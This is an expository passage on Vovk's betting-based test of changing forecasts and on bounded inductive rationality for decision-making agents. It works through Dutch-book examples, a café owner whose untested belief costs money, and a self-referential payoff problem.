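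Bettors can avoid the wait by trading on changes in the forecast. This matters for an agent with limited computing power, which may change its forecast without new evidence, just because it has thought for longer. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a bettor who knows in advance how the agent will revise its forecasts. Suppose the agent gives rain on Sunday a probability of 0.6 today and expects to announce either 0.7 or 0.3 tomorrow, with equal probability, so that tomorrow's forecast is 0.5 on average.

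The bettor sells the agent a rain ticket for 0.6 and pays the agent 0.5 for a contract worth tomorrow's ticket price. The next day, the contract pays exactly enough to buy the ticket back, so the bettor keeps 0.1. If the agent must always be able to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, the bettor can extract at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the agent's wealth.

Vovk shows that no such sure gain exists if the bettor sees the forecasts but not the plan. Any series of forecasts could come from a coherent agent with information that the bettor lacks. For example, a satellite picture might explain a fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

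Skeptic can grow rich while risking little, even if no single trade is certain to win. In Vovk's game for changing forecasts, Skeptic buys tickets at today's prices and can sell them at tomorrow's. If a ticket's price keeps moving between 0.3 and 0.6, Skeptic can double the capital in each cycle by buying at 0.3 and selling at 0.6. After seven cycles, Skeptic has 128 times the starting sum, which casts serious doubt on the forecasts.

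Vovk divides Skeptic's gain into two parts, one from a bet on the next outcome and one from a bet on how far the new forecast departs from what the old one implied. Skeptic gains nothing from the second bet if the agent revises strictly by Bayes' rule. Vovk's test does not require Bayes' rule, so it also suits an agent still working through old information. Bettors can exploit such an agent only if they can predict the direction of its revisions.

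If a claim never settles, bettors can trade only on price changes. Vovk compares such claims to stocks, whose prices can vary forever. An agent that always prices such a claim at 0.5 cannot lose money on it, but this is no evidence that 0.5 is a reasonable price.

### When the agent's acts change the outcomes

Vovk intends regret bounds only for small decision-makers, such as the fruit grower, whose decisions do not affect the weather. In his example of what can go wrong otherwise, the agent starts with the theory that the outcome will always be 0, and Reality copies each of the agent's decisions.

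For example, a café owner might think nobody would come in the evening. Staying closed costs 1 in rent, and opening to an empty room would cost 2. In fact the café would fill up whenever it opened, and the takings would cover all the costs. The owner stays closed, gives evening customers a probability of 0, and is right every night, so Skeptic cannot make any money against these forecasts. Staying closed is optimal given the owner's beliefs, and no evening contradicts them, but the owner loses 1 a night that opening would have saved.

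Vovk suggests that a skeptic who tests a theory should sometimes act on its rivals in the real world, not just place imaginary bets. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends logical induction to decisions and requires such tests. It also requires that the agent not overestimate its average reward in the long run. Each hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all computer programs of up to 8 megabytes, recommends an act and promises a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in its tests grows without limit.

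Suppose the café owner's reward is 0.5 for staying closed, 1 for a full evening and 0 for an empty one, and some hypothesis recommends opening and promises 0.9. Every test brings a reward of 1, which is more than promised, so the owner can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the owner must expect at least 0.9 a night, and must also earn that much on average to avoid overestimating. The owner must therefore open on at least 80% of evenings in the long run. In the same way, the agent learns to avoid Dutch books, because refusing every bet is an option with a guaranteed result.

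The theory also covers some choices where the agent's decision affects what the options are worth. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or choose a box that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, would face a contradiction, because whichever option it was going to choose, the other would be worth more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 0.5 and to expect a payoff of 0.5.

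This removes only part of Vovk's restriction. The agent learns which action gives the highest reward in the current round and ignores the effects on later rounds, so it would not notice if opening tonight drove away next month's customers. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict a higher reward than the agent expects, which is safe only if no single test can do irreparable damage.
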